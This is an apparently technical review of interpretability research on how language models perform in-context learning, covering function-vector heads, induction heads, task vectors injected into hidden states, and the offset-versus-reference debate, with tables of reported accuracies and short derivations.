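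Function-vector heads attend more to clear examples in the normal model than when the examples are isolated. On past-tense prompts with ten examples, three of them clear, the clear ones' share of these heads' attention rose from 32% with isolated examples to 61% in the normal model.

The heads attend somewhat more to clear examples even in the isolated case, which is a little surprising because an isolated example has no others to be compared with. The keys seem to cause this, since the effect disappeared when Wang and colleagues gave ambiguous examples the keys of clear ones. One possible explanation is that these heads attend more to pairs whose output differs from the input, which would pick out the clear examples in four of the five ambiguous tasks. The Japanese task is the exception, since an English word never looks like its Japanese translation, and attention there becomes much less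 concentrated than on the other four. But its fitted weights are still higher for the clear examples, so this can't be the whole explanation.

To separate the two routes, Wang and colleagues took queries and keys from one version of the model and values from the other. Let $F(q,v)$ be the accuracy of the resulting function vector, where 1 means "from the normal model" and 0 means "from the model with isolated examples". The contribution of the queries and keys is their average gain under both settings of the values:

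$$\phi_{QK} = \tfrac12\big[F(1,0)-F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[F(1,1)-F(0,1)\big].$$

The contribution of the values is defined the same way, with the roles swapped. Across 180 combinations of model, task, number of examples and order on ambiguous prompts, queries and keys added at least five percentage points in 146 and values in 56. Values did so without queries and keys in only three. On ordinary prompts, neither added five points in 48 of 90 combinations. So letting examples attend to each other helps mostly when some of them are ambiguous, and mostly by changing where the heads attend.

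The query vector at the final token gets its information mainly from the examples. In one case shown in the slides, using the query vector from a prompt with a different query word lowered the function vector's accuracy from 52% to 39%, while using one from a prompt with unrelated examples lowered it to 19%. For capitalization, however, the query word mattered more.

The replacement examples don't have to demonstrate the right task. In an exploratory test, query vectors from prompts that repeated each input or reversed each input-output pair often worked about as well as the original query vectors. If this holds up, attention from the final token can locate the informative examples without the model first identifying the exact task.

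Theory also gives a reason to expect this arrangement. Wang and colleagues analyse a simplified transformer with one attention head that must tell two tasks apart. They argue that, with penalties on long vectors and abrupt changes in the output, the best solution has every clear example of a task produce the same vector, and has the head attend less to ambiguous examples whenever clear ones are present. However, real models have many layers and tasks, and training may not find the best solution.

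### Induction heads are mostly different heads

Before anyone had described function vectors, induction heads were the leading candidate for the mechanism of in-context learning. After a text like "A B … A", an induction head attends to B and raises the probability that B comes next. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that these heads drive in-context learning.

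Induction heads and function-vector heads are easy to confuse because they can attend to the same words. At the final arrow of "hot → cold, up → down, big → ", an induction head attends to "cold" and "down" because those words followed earlier arrows, and function-vector heads attend to them too. Researchers therefore identify induction heads using text that contains no task. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) repeat a sequence of 50 random tokens and measure how strongly a head attends from each token in the second copy to the token that followed the same token in the first copy.

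Todd and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-J. The three induction heads among its top ten function-vector heads scored 0.56, 0.49 and 0.31. For comparison, *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) found that only about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B reach 0.3. Several of GPT-J's other top heads attend to example outputs in few-shot prompts but show no similar pattern on random tokens, so their attention to the outputs needs another explanation.

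The overlap is smaller still in the 12 models that Yin and Steinhardt examined, which have between 70 million and 7 billion weights. They compared the 2% of heads with the highest induction scores to the 2% with the highest function-vector scores. The two sets shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five. But the two scores are correlated. In most of the models, function-vector heads rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and induction heads rank about as high for function-vector score.

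Because of this correlation, removing induction heads also removes some function-vector heads, so the results of such experiments can be misleading. Yin and Steinhardt removed heads by replacing their outputs with averages over the whole dataset, then measured accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks that they had not used to choose the heads. Removing either kind lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, and removing function-vector heads lowered it most. When they removed induction heads but kept the top 2% of function-vector heads, accuracy in models with more than a billion weights fell no more than when they removed random heads. When they removed function-vector heads but kept the top induction heads, accuracy still fell substantially.

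Model size and the choice of measure explain much of the disagreement with earlier work. In the smallest model, with 70 million weights, induction heads and function-vector heads mattered about equally, and much of the earlier evidence came from small models. Olsson and colleagues also measured in-context learning differently, as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads matter more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million weights, though the gap narrows with size. This seems plausible because long texts repeat names and phrases that a model can copy, while a prompt asking for the opposite of "big" doesn't contain the answer.

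Removing a whole group of heads shows only their net effect, and some of the heads may suppress the right answer. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* examined candidate function-vector heads in three Pythia models on two families of rules. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule family.

### How the heads develop during training

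The Pythia models come with saved copies from various points in training, which let Yin and Steinhardt track how both kinds of head form. Induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads appear at around step 16,000 and keep strengthening until training ends. Few-shot accuracy starts to rise at about the time induction heads appear, then keeps improving gradually.

Many function-vector heads start out as induction heads. Their induction scores rise early in training, then decline as their function-vector scores grow. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from a function-vector head into an induction head. They conjecture that a model first learns to find and copy what followed a similar token, and that this helps some heads later learn to pass on something more abstract from the same position.

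Yin and Steinhardt also consider another interpretation, in which these heads perform both induction and function-vector roles, and their induction scores fall only because their attention spreads out. The removal experiments count against this, since removing function-vector heads without high induction scores still hurts performance a lot. But the stepping-stone account doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Suppressing induction heads during training would be a good test of whether function-vector heads can form without them, which Yin and Steinhardt leave to future work.

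### Recognising a task and learning a mapping

Examples give a model at least two kinds of information. In a prompt that labels film reviews "positive" or "negative", they show which answers are possible and which kind of review gets which answer. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) call the use of the first kind "task recognition" and the use of the second "task learning", and look for separate attention heads responsible for each.

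Their scores depend on how a model turns its final state into words. Every token in the vocabulary has an output vector $u$, and the model favours tokens whose output vectors align with its final state. The vectors for "positive" and "negative" together span a plane. If $P$ is the projection onto that plane and $a$ is a head's output, the recognition score is $\lVert Pa\rVert$, the length of the part of $a$ that lies in the plane. The learning score measures whether that part favours the correct label $y$ over the wrong labels $y'$:

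$$\frac{\text{average over } y' \text{ of } a\cdot(u_y-u_{y'})}{\lVert Pa\rVert}.$$

A head that promotes both labels equally can have a high recognition score, but its learning score is zero.

Yang and colleagues tested six models on seven classification datasets, with eight examples per prompt. The tasks included judging sentiment and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In Llama-3-8B, removing the top 3% of recognition heads reduced the share of answers that matched any of the prompt's labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the same number of learning heads lowered that share by only about 10%, but lowered accuracy by about 30%. Without its learning heads, the model still mostly picks one of the available labels, but it picks the wrong one more often.

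They then scrambled the letters of the example texts, which left no mapping to learn, and found that removing the learning heads barely mattered. When they instead replaced the labels with arbitrary ones such as "0" and "1", removing the recognition heads had little effect. Yang and colleagues take this as further evidence that the two kinds of head are independent. But the second result counts against the idea that recognition heads pick up whatever labels a prompt uses, because they should then be needed for "0" and "1" as well. Perhaps some recognition heads are specific to the original labels.

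Induction heads resemble recognition heads. The top 10% of induction heads rank on average around the top 20% for recognition but only the top 50% for learning, which is no better than chance. Removing either induction heads or recognition heads did similar damage. This appears to contradict Yin and Steinhardt, but Yang and colleagues attribute the damage from removing induction heads to the overlap between the two groups, which Yin and Steinhardt controlled for. Copying is also more useful in classification, where the right answer has usually already appeared in the prompt.

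The best heads for building the vector depend on the task. In classification, injecting the summed outputs of recognition heads into zero-shot prompts raised accuracy to few-shot levels, while learning heads helped less. When the task was to write a short film review with a given sentiment, a language model rated the results higher if the vector came from learning heads. A vector that scores well on classification may therefore represent little more than the list of possible labels.

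The top recognition heads also stay much the same from one dataset to the next, whereas the learning heads vary. Together with the results from Wang and colleagues, this is fairly good evidence that models use a common procedure for many tasks, in which some of the same heads extract information from the examples, attend more to the clear ones, and sum the results. But the procedure can be the same even if the information it combines differs from task to task. The additivity within a prompt also isn't evidence that the vectors of different tasks add, because Wang and colleagues only summed vectors from examples of a single task, which were already similar.

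## Can one hidden state replace all the examples?

A function vector contains only the outputs of a few chosen attention heads. Hendel and colleagues instead copied the whole hidden state at the last arrow of one few-shot prompt into a prompt with no examples. The seven models they tested could mostly still do the task.

### A learning step and an application step

In the equation $T([S,x]) = f(x;\mathcal{A}(S))$, $\mathcal{A}$ is a learning step that turns the examples $S$ into a vector, much as ordinary training turns a dataset into parameters, and $f$ applies that vector to the query $x$. Hendel and colleagues call the vector $\theta$. They propose that the model builds $\theta$ at the last arrow in the layers up to some layer $L$, and applies it to the query in the layers above $L$.

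An ordinary run can't test this, because it mixes the two steps. In "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn → ", the last arrow comes after "Corn", so even in the early layers its state may contain something about corn. The later layers can also still attend to "Apple" and "Red". The experiment closes both routes:

1. Give the model the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum", and record the last arrow's hidden state after layer $L$. This is $\theta$.
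2. Give the model only "Corn → " and overwrite the arrow's state after layer $L$ with $\theta$.
3. Let the remaining layers run and read off the answer.

Unlike adding a function vector, overwriting the arrow's hidden state with $\theta$ erases any information about "Corn" already stored there. The layers above $L$ must then retrieve that information again from the query's own position, while $\theta$ may still contain traces of the dummy query, "Plum". Blocking the arrow's attention to the query would have made the dummy unnecessary, but Hendel and colleagues report that this worked poorly.

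To find $L$, they tried a range of layers and kept the one with the highest accuracy on a separate development set. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers. The peak came at a similar layer in all three LLaMA models, which have 32, 40 and 60 layers, so building $\theta$ seems to take roughly the same number of layers whatever the model's depth.

### How much accuracy survives

The 18 tasks cover letters and lists, translation, grammar, and facts, and every answer is a single token. On average, the vector preserved about 80 to 90% of the accuracy that the models reached with examples. With neither examples nor the vector, they reached 10 to 20%. Here are some results for LLaMA 13B, as the share of queries answered correctly.

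| Task | No examples | Task vector | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter (a → b) | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Previous letter (b → a) | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| First item of a list | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Last item of a list | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Country to capital | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Antonym | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| English to French | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Present to past tense | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

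The past tense is the most impressive case, because the model almost never gives it on its own but always does with the vector. Choosing the first item of a list is the least informative, since the model usually does that anyway. The average also hides some large losses in smaller models. In Pythia 2.8B, the vector for English-to-Spanish translation scored 0.26, compared with 0.76 for the examples. The gap was much smaller for Spanish to English, where the vector scored 0.76 and the examples 0.82.

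If $\theta$ represents the task, it shouldn't depend much on which examples or dummy query produced it. Hendel and colleagues extracted 50 vectors per task from LLaMA 7B, varying both, and found that vectors for the same task lay closer together than vectors for different tasks. However, all the prompts had the same arrow format, so the experiment doesn't show whether the vectors are stable across formats.

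They also converted $\theta$ into words by applying the model's final step to it and listing the top-ranked tokens. For French-to-English translation in LLaMA 13B, the list included "English" and "translate", neither of which was in the prompt, but most of the other words had nothing to do with translation. In GPT-J, the top words for the capitals task were mostly cities ("London", "Paris", "Berlin"), and those for the "-ing" form of verbs were words such as "getting", "storing" and "working". So in GPT-J, $\theta$ looks more like a blend of possible answers than the name of a task.

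### When the vector contradicts the examples

Removing the examples shows that the model can work from $\theta$ alone, but it doesn't show that the model relies on $\theta$ when the examples are there. To test this, Hendel and colleagues kept the examples of one task in the prompt and overwrote the last arrow's state with the vector for another task, so the later layers could follow either the examples or the vector.

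| Examples show | Vector injected | Accuracy on the examples' task, nothing injected | Accuracy on the injected task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Uppercase | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Past tense | "-ing" form | 0.96 | 0.95 |

In all three pairs, the model usually followed the injected task rather than the examples. This is good evidence against the nearest-neighbour picture, in which the model keeps comparing the query with the examples until the end, because such a model should have ignored the vector. But the test favoured the injected task, because overwriting also deleted the state that the examples had produced at the arrow. The examples could then influence the answer only through whatever the later layers read from them afresh. The published figures also don't show how many of the remaining answers in the first two pairs followed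 the examples and how many were wrong under both tasks.

### The vector as one blended example

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, by Dong, Jiang, Zhu and Ning (2025), conjectures that an injected task vector $\theta$ acts as a single worked example, formed as a weighted sum of the original ones. One half of the vector would be a weighted sum of the examples' inputs, and the other half a weighted sum of their outputs. Turning the vector into words would use the output half and give a mixture of answers, which is consistent with GPT-J's lists of likely answers.

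If they are right, a task vector has a limit that a prompt full of examples doesn't. They analyze linear transformers, which omit the softmax step that normally turns attention scores into weights. The tasks are linear too. Each input is a vector $x_i$, and its output is $y_i = Wx_i$ for some hidden matrix $W$ that the model must infer. Earlier work had shown that a trained attention layer of this kind behaves like one step of gradient descent on an estimate of $W$.

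That step is easy to write out. The squared error is $\tfrac12\sum_i \lVert Wx_i - y_i\rVert^2$, and its gradient at $W=0$ is $-\sum_i y_ix_i^\top$. One step downhill from zero therefore gives the estimate

$$W' \propto y_1x_1^\top + y_2x_2^\top + \dots + y_nx_n^\top.$$

Each term $y_ix_i^\top$ is a matrix of rank one, which means that all its outputs lie on a single line. A sum of $n$ such terms can have rank up to $n$, so enough examples can pin down a complicated $W$. A task vector, by contrast, supplies only one blended input $\bar x$ and one blended output $\bar y$, and the estimate shrinks to

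$$W' \propto \bar y\,\bar x^\top, \qquad\text{so}\qquad W'x \propto (\bar x\cdot x)\,\bar y.$$

Whatever the query, the prediction is a multiple of $\bar y$.

To see what this rules out, take the task of swapping two items, $a=(1,0)$ and $b=(0,1)$. The examples are $a \to b$ and $b \to a$. If the model has both examples separately, its estimate is

$$ba^\top + ab^\top = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

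which sends $a$ to $b$ and $b$ to $a$, as it should. This matrix has rank two. If the model has only their average, then $\bar x = \bar y = (\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and

$$\bar y\,\bar x^\top = \frac14\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which sends both $a$ and $b$ to $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$, exactly halfway between the two answers.

Weighting the examples differently wouldn't help. A rank-one matrix sends every vector to one line, so if it swaps $a$ and $b$, both must lie on that line and $b = ca$ for some number $c$. Swapping twice returns $a$, so $c^2=1$. A rank-one matrix can therefore swap two items only if they are identical or exact opposites.

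Dong and colleagues offer some experimental evidence for the blended-example picture. In a linear transformer they trained, injecting a task vector worked about as well as giving one real example, though they ran this test on tasks whose $W$ already had rank one. In a real language model, they traced which tokens influenced the answer at each layer and found that the final arrow drew on all the example outputs just before the layer where injection worked best.

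### Tasks that run in both directions

To test this directly, Dong and colleagues merged tasks with their inverses to make what they call bijection tasks. In "a → A, B → b, c → C, D → ", for example, the model has to switch each letter's case, so the answer is "d". The table shows accuracies for Llama 7B with ten examples. The first two columns of numbers give the vector's accuracy when all the examples go in the same direction.

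| Task | Vector, forward only | Vector, backward only | Examples, both ways | Vector, both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase and uppercase | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| English and French | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| English and Italian | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| English and Spanish | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Present and "-ing" form | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Present and past | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
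| Present and past participle | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Singular and plural | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The result for letter case is the clearest. Given the examples, the model scores perfectly. Given the vector instead, it produces the right letter but gets the case right only about half the time, consistent with the halfway prediction.

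The other rows are harder to interpret because accuracy also drops with the examples. Across the eight tasks that combine two different mappings, accuracy with examples averages 0.92 in a single direction and 0.69 in both. With the vector, the averages are 0.85 and 0.42. Accuracy falls by about a quarter with the examples and by half with the vector, but some of the vector's failure comes from tasks that the model never properly learned from the prompt.

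The dummy query at the end of the prompt that produces the vector could also explain the 50% accuracy, without any limit from rank. In a two-way task, the dummy calls for only one of the two directions. If the dummy is "D", the state at the last arrow may encode "make this lowercase" instead of "switch the case", and injecting that state after a new letter would give the right answer half the time. Sorting the results by whether the dummy and the real query had the same case would separate the two explanations. If the dummy sets the direction, accuracy should be near 100% when the cases match and near zero when they don't. If rank is the problem, accuracy shouldn't depend on whether they match.

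### Why antonyms work

Antonyms also work in both directions, since "happy" maps to "sad" and "sad" maps to "happy". Yet one vector handles them nearly as well as the examples do, both here and in the experiments of Hendel and colleagues. Dong and colleagues treat antonyms as the permitted case where the two items are exact opposites, $x=-y$, and copying as the case where $x=y$.

This seems unlikely to be the reason. It would require the model to represent "happy" and "sad" as vectors pointing in opposite directions. But language models learn from context, and antonyms occur in very similar contexts, so their vectors tend to be similar.

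A more basic problem is that the argument considers one pair at a time, but a single matrix must handle every pair in a task. To turn every adjective $x$ into $-x$, the matrix's rank must be at least the number of dimensions the adjectives span. Copying 26 unrelated letters would take rank 26. A rank-one matrix can't copy two unrelated letters, because all its outputs lie on one line, and for the same reason it can't send France to Paris and Japan to Tokyo. Task vectors work for all of these tasks. Taken literally, the rank-one limit also rules out nearly every one-way task in the table, so it can't explain why some tasks work and others fail.

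The likelier explanation for the successes is that the model already has the function. Suppose that training has left a function $g$ in the weights that returns a word's opposite. The task vector then doesn't have to contain the mapping at all. It only has to switch $g$ on:

$$f(x;\theta_{\text{antonym}}) = g(x).$$

Because $g$ can be as complicated as the weights allow, it can swap thousands of pairs regardless of the rank of anything built from $\theta$, just as a single page number can pick out a page with any number of entries. The limit therefore applies only to a mapping that the model has to assemble from the examples, such as a random $W$, and not to a function it has already learned.

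The no-example scores in Hendel and colleagues partly support this. Their models answered with an antonym 19 to 43% of the time before seeing any example, which suggests that the function was already available and easily triggered. The same models produced past tenses at most 3% of the time, yet the past-tense vectors worked very well, so a function can evidently be available without being a default.

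On this view, the bijection results show a narrower limit than one on task vectors in general. "Give the opposite" is the same instruction for "happy" and "sad", but "switch the case" means "make it uppercase" for some letters and "make it lowercase" for others. A model may have learned these two functions separately without learning a single function that covers both, in which case there would be no combined function for a vector to activate.

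### More than one vector

If a task vector acts like one example, several vectors should act like several examples. Dong and colleagues tested this with few-shot prompts, in which every example has its own arrow. They replaced the hidden state at each arrow with a vector from a different ten-example prompt, and compared this with replacing only the hidden state at the last arrow.

On the two-way tasks with four examples in the prompt, Llama 13B scored 67.2% with nothing injected, 70.4% with one vector, and 72.5% with five. Averaged over all the tasks, the scores were 81.5%, 84.7%, and 85.6%. In Pythia 12B, going from one vector to five raised the average only from 79.6% to 79.9%, a gain smaller than the variation between repeated trials.

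Dong and colleagues describe the gains as modest. Even these gains somewhat overstate the benefit of the vectors, because each of the five vectors adds information from ten further examples that the plain prompt lacks, and the reported vector scores come from whichever layer worked best. A prompt that already contains four examples is also a fairly weak test of the rank argument, because the model can learn about both directions from those examples.

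In the conflict experiment, overwriting the last arrow alone was enough to change the task, which contradicts the linear theory, in which every arrow should matter equally. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to causal attention. A token in a language model can attend only to what came before it, so only the last arrow can draw on the whole prompt, whereas in their theoretical model every arrow can attend to the whole prompt.

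The arrows also matter little in this theory. The linear transformers did just as well on prompts without arrows as with them. According to the analysis, the summaries stored at the arrows reduce errors only if training randomly deletes tokens, in which case they serve as spare copies of the examples. The theory therefore does not require a model to route its answer through a task vector.

### Small models that manage without one

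In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to check whether task vectors form automatically along with in-context learning. In their main task, the model has to infer a linear function $y = w^\top x$ from up to 63 pairs of $x$ and $y$, where $w$ consists of six numbers that the model isn't shown. An ideal task vector would contain only $w$.

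In a three-layer model, injecting a hidden state from a prompt with examples into a prompt with only a query gave a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random predictions. The state therefore contained a good deal of information about the function, but the model made more accurate predictions when given the examples themselves. Yang and colleagues describe such vectors as weak and entangled with information about the queries.

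The vectors were also fragile. They were clearest in models of moderate depth. In eight-layer models, the injected states produced nearly random answers, even though those models learned well from examples. In several models, the vectors were most distinct after about four examples and became less distinct as more were added. Yang and colleagues suggest that a deeper model may compute the answer directly from all the examples in one pass and rely less on a stored summary.

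The vector's position also depended on the prompt format. When they placed a separator between each input and output, as in the arrow prompts, they found no sign of a task vector. It appeared only when inputs and outputs alternated directly and the prompt began with a special token, where they could inject the vector. They suggest that an arrow's meaning in ordinary text cues a pretrained language model to summarize the task, while the separator has no meaning for a small model trained on numbers. The linear transformers of Dong and colleagues did form summaries at their arrows, but unlike the small transformers, those models can attend in both directions and have explicit information about position.

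Yang and colleagues then changed the training objective so that the model would form a strong vector at a layer of their choice. To the usual error on prompts with examples, they added the error that the model makes when it sees only a new query $x_{\text{test}}$ and an injected state $\tau$:

$$\text{loss} = \ell\big(\text{prediction from the examples}\big) + \ell\big(\text{prediction from } x_{\text{test}} \text{ and } \tau\big).$$

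With this extra term, the injected vector worked about as well as the examples in eight-layer models if the chosen layer was in the middle or near the end. Ordinary in-context learning got no worse. The models were also more robust in some cases outside their training, such as prompts where the rule changes partway through, though the benefit was slight on quadratic functions.

A model can thus be good at in-context learning without condensing the task into one state, and it can learn to condense the task with little downside. In-context learning therefore doesn't require task vectors. Large language models happen to have developed them, perhaps because of what their training text contains.

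### A vector that forms just before the answer

Even in large models, the vector seems to exist only briefly. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for it at different tokens in Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion weights and Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion. Their prompts use the "Q:" and "A:" format. They copied the state of each formatting token (the "Q", the colon after it, the line break, the "A" and the final colon) from a few-shot prompt into the same token of a zero-shot prompt.

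Only the state of the final colon, right before the answer, reliably made the model perform the task. On most tasks, the states of the other tokens restored almost none of the model's performance. Yet a linear classifier could use the state of any of these tokens to identify which of 14 tasks the prompt demonstrated, with almost perfect accuracy. Differences in vocabulary can't explain all of that accuracy, since the classifier also did well on nine list tasks that draw on the same words.

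So information about the task is present through most of the prompt, but largely in a form that has little effect when copied. This form overlaps with the one at the final colon. When Li and colleagues copied the state of the colon after "Q" into the final colon instead, this partly restored the task, and a classifier trained only on the other tokens could still identify the task at the final colon.

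The vector at the final colon improves with more examples. Li and colleagues varied the number from none to 32, and on 12 of the 14 tasks the vector's accuracy kept pace with the full prompt's. The exceptions in Gemma were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. For example, the colour count for "snake, gold, indigo" is "two". The models got much better at counting as the number of examples rose, but with 32 examples the vector recovered less than half of the full prompt's accuracy.

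Counting may require the model to keep a running tally, which one hidden state at one token might not be able to start. This doesn't explain every failure, because in Qwen3 the vectors also failed on French translation and on picking the first word of a list.

One hidden state also falls short when a prompt requires several answers. Some prompts asked for an opposite, a capital and a French translation in a row, so that "upper, Greece, artists" becomes "lower, Athens, artistes". The vector from the final colon helped with the first answer but little with the rest. Li and colleagues then intervened at the commas between answers. Copying the state from the matching comma in a few-shot prompt produced a correct next answer 30 to 46% of the time in Gemma and 20 to 29% in Qwen3, but under 2% of the answers after that were correct. Copying the colon's state into the comma worked at most 0.4% of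 the time.

This suggests that the models represent each part of such a task only when it is needed, and that the state before an answer encodes mainly what to do next. It also makes the dummy-query explanation of the bijection results more plausible, because if the arrow's state encodes the next step rather than the whole rule, a dummy letter in the wrong case would make it encode the wrong step.

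On some longer tasks, though, including some that repeat one operation or rearrange a list, a single injection at the colon supported the rest of the answer, not just one output word. Li and colleagues found the same timing with function vectors in Qwen3, so the pattern isn't limited to copying a whole hidden state. In Gemma 3, they couldn't get function vectors to restore the tasks, possibly because of how those models rescale their activations.

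### Replacing the examples with two trained vectors

Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, train two vectors on labelled answers instead of extracting them from a prompt. They keep the model's weights fixed and add the vectors to the token embeddings before the first layer. They add a "readout vector" to the last token of the prompt and the words that introduce the answer, and a "context vector" to the query and most of the remaining text.

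They tested the method on the same 18 tasks that Hendel and colleagues used, in GPT-J, LLaMA 7B and three Pythia models. These are the average accuracies.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No examples | 12.5% |
| 1 example | 64.3% |
| 5 examples | 86.8% |
| 15 examples | 90.8% |
| Function vector | 48.2% |
| Task vector | 75.8% |
| Two trained vectors | 91.5% |

The trained vectors do slightly better than 15 examples, but they learn from up to 256 labelled queries per task. The extracted task vector does better than one example and clearly worse than five. This counts against the idea that it acts as exactly one example, although a blend of 15 examples could well be more typical of the task than any single example.

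Ding and colleagues found that a single trained vector shared by all the tokens scored between 27.5 and 43.7 points lower than two vectors, depending on the case. They attribute the gap to where the vector goes. Before training, they measured which change to the embeddings would most improve the answer. The best change for the answer-producing tokens was almost unrelated to the best change for the others, with cosine similarities between −0.15 and 0.20, so a shared vector can't suit both groups. One vector can still supply more than one example's worth of information. In a middle layer, one can be enough, as Kang and colleagues found when their fine-tuned function vectors roughly matched ten examples in GPT-J.

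Ding and colleagues also added the two vectors separately in Idefics2, a model that answers questions about photographs. Without either vector, the first token of the right answer often ranked first among the task's possible answers, but the model almost never produced it. Adding only the context vector improved the ranking but rarely changed the output, while adding only the readout vector was enough to make the model answer. Most of the readout vector's effect on the last token was the same for every question, so it apparently sets the form of the answer, while the rest of the network determines the answer itself.

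## Does the vector perform the task or call it up?

An injected vector could produce an answer in two ways. On the offset account, the vector itself moves the model's representation of the query word to the representation of the answer, as the difference between "king" and "man" takes "woman" to "queen". On the reference account, the vector makes the later layers run a procedure for finding opposites that they learned in training, without itself containing the step from "big" to "small". A line of code can similarly run a long program by calling its name. The function $g$ that let one vector handle antonyms despite the rank-one limit was a procedure of this kind.

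In the offset account, the answer is $w+v$, where $w$ is the representation of the query word and $v$ is the injected vector. In the reference account, the answer is $g_v(w)$, where $g_v$ is the function the later layers compute when $v$ is present. Addition is one possible $g_v$, so supporting the reference account requires showing that the later layers do more than add.

Todd and colleagues offer three such arguments, based on tasks that run in cycles, the words a vector decodes to, and the layers where injection works.

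### Opposites and other cycles

Suppose that one offset $v$ turned every word into its opposite. Then

$$\text{big} + v = \text{small} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{small} + v = \text{big}.$$

Together these give $\text{big} + 2v = \text{big}$, so $v = 0$, and "big" and "small" would have to be the same vector. The same argument applies to longer cycles. Seven steps forward from Monday lead back to Monday, so an offset for "next day" would have to satisfy $7v = 0$.

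A model doesn't have to land exactly on the answer, though. It only has to end up nearer to the answer than to other words, which this proof doesn't cover. But the proof is easy to extend. Let $d = w' - w$ be the difference between one word in the cycle and the next. Then $w+v$ is nearer to $w'$ than to $w$ only if

$$\lVert v-d\rVert^2 < \lVert v\rVert^2, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad v\cdot d > \tfrac12\lVert d\rVert^2.$$

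We can add up this inequality over every step of the cycle. The steps lead back to the starting word, so the differences $d$ sum to zero, and so does the left side. But the right side is positive, so at least one step must fail, even if the model only needs to come close.

If the days of the week lay along a line, a single offset could move from each day to the next and fail only from Sunday to Monday. The informative cases are therefore those where a sequence wraps around. With a vector for "next item", GPT-J answers "December" with "January" and "z" with "a". With a vector for "previous item", it answers "January" with "December". Without a vector, it repeats the query in all three cases. These are only a few sample outputs, and the accuracy scores for the two tasks also include numbers, which never wrap around, so it isn't clear how reliably the vectors produce wraparound answers.

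The argument from cycles is convincing, but it shows only that something after the injection must treat "big" and "small" differently. The computation involved could be simple. For example, the later layers might represent size along one direction and reverse the query's position on it.

### Decoding the vector into words

Even if a vector isn't a step between words, it might work by making a certain set of words more likely. The logit lens can show which words those would be. A model normally turns only its last hidden state into a prediction, by rescaling the state and comparing it with an output vector for every token. The logit lens applies these operations to a state from an earlier layer, or to a vector that researchers have built, to produce a ranking of the whole vocabulary. Todd and colleagues applied it to GPT-J's function vectors.

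| Task | Highest-ranked tokens |
|---|---|
| Singular to plural | cards, stocks, helmets, items, phones |
| Present to past | received, changed, killed, answered |
| Country to capital | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London, Madrid |
| Sentiment | positive, negative, neutral |
| Antonym | lesser, counterpart, wrong, negate, destroy |
| Synonym | edible, adjective, noun, slang, caster |
| English to French | mostly nonsense, with fragments such as "masc" and "embr" |

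For many tasks, the vector's top tokens are possible answers. The antonym vector's top tokens are words that suggest reversal, and hardly any of the French vector's are recognisable. The French and Spanish vectors share four of their top five tokens, although one makes GPT-J produce French and the other Spanish, so the top tokens don't show what distinguishes the two languages.

Todd and colleagues tested whether the decoded words are enough by searching for new vectors that decode to the same distribution as the original, then injecting them into zero-shot prompts. One version matched only the 100 highest-ranked tokens, and another matched all of the roughly 50,000.

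| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalize | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

For most tasks, a list of likely words is not enough. The exception is capitals, where matching the top 100 tokens gives 58.1%. Making city names more likely may be most of what this task requires when the prompt already contains "France". Oddly, matching the full vocabulary does worse, even though it includes the top 100 tokens. But both results have standard deviations of 15 to 19 points, so the search may have found better vectors in one case than in the other.

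The full-vocabulary results are weaker evidence than they seem. A vector in GPT-J has a few thousand entries, while the decoded distribution has about 50,000. In general, only one direction can produce a given distribution exactly, so a perfect match would recover the original vector, except for properties such as its length that the rescaling removes. The lost accuracy must then come from those properties or from small errors in the match, rather than from other information that decoding can't capture. The experiment does show that much of a vector's effect depends on components that barely influence the top-ranked words.

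The capital vector favours different words for different queries, which is more direct evidence against a fixed list of favoured words. When the query is "South Africa", the vector makes "Pret", the start of "Pretoria", about 110 times as likely (its log-probability rises by 4.7). "London" ranks near the top when Todd and colleagues decode the vector, but here it becomes only about four times as likely (a rise of 1.3). When the query is "Syria", "Damascus" gains the most. An offset would also favour different words for different queries, since the same step leads from different countries to different capitals.

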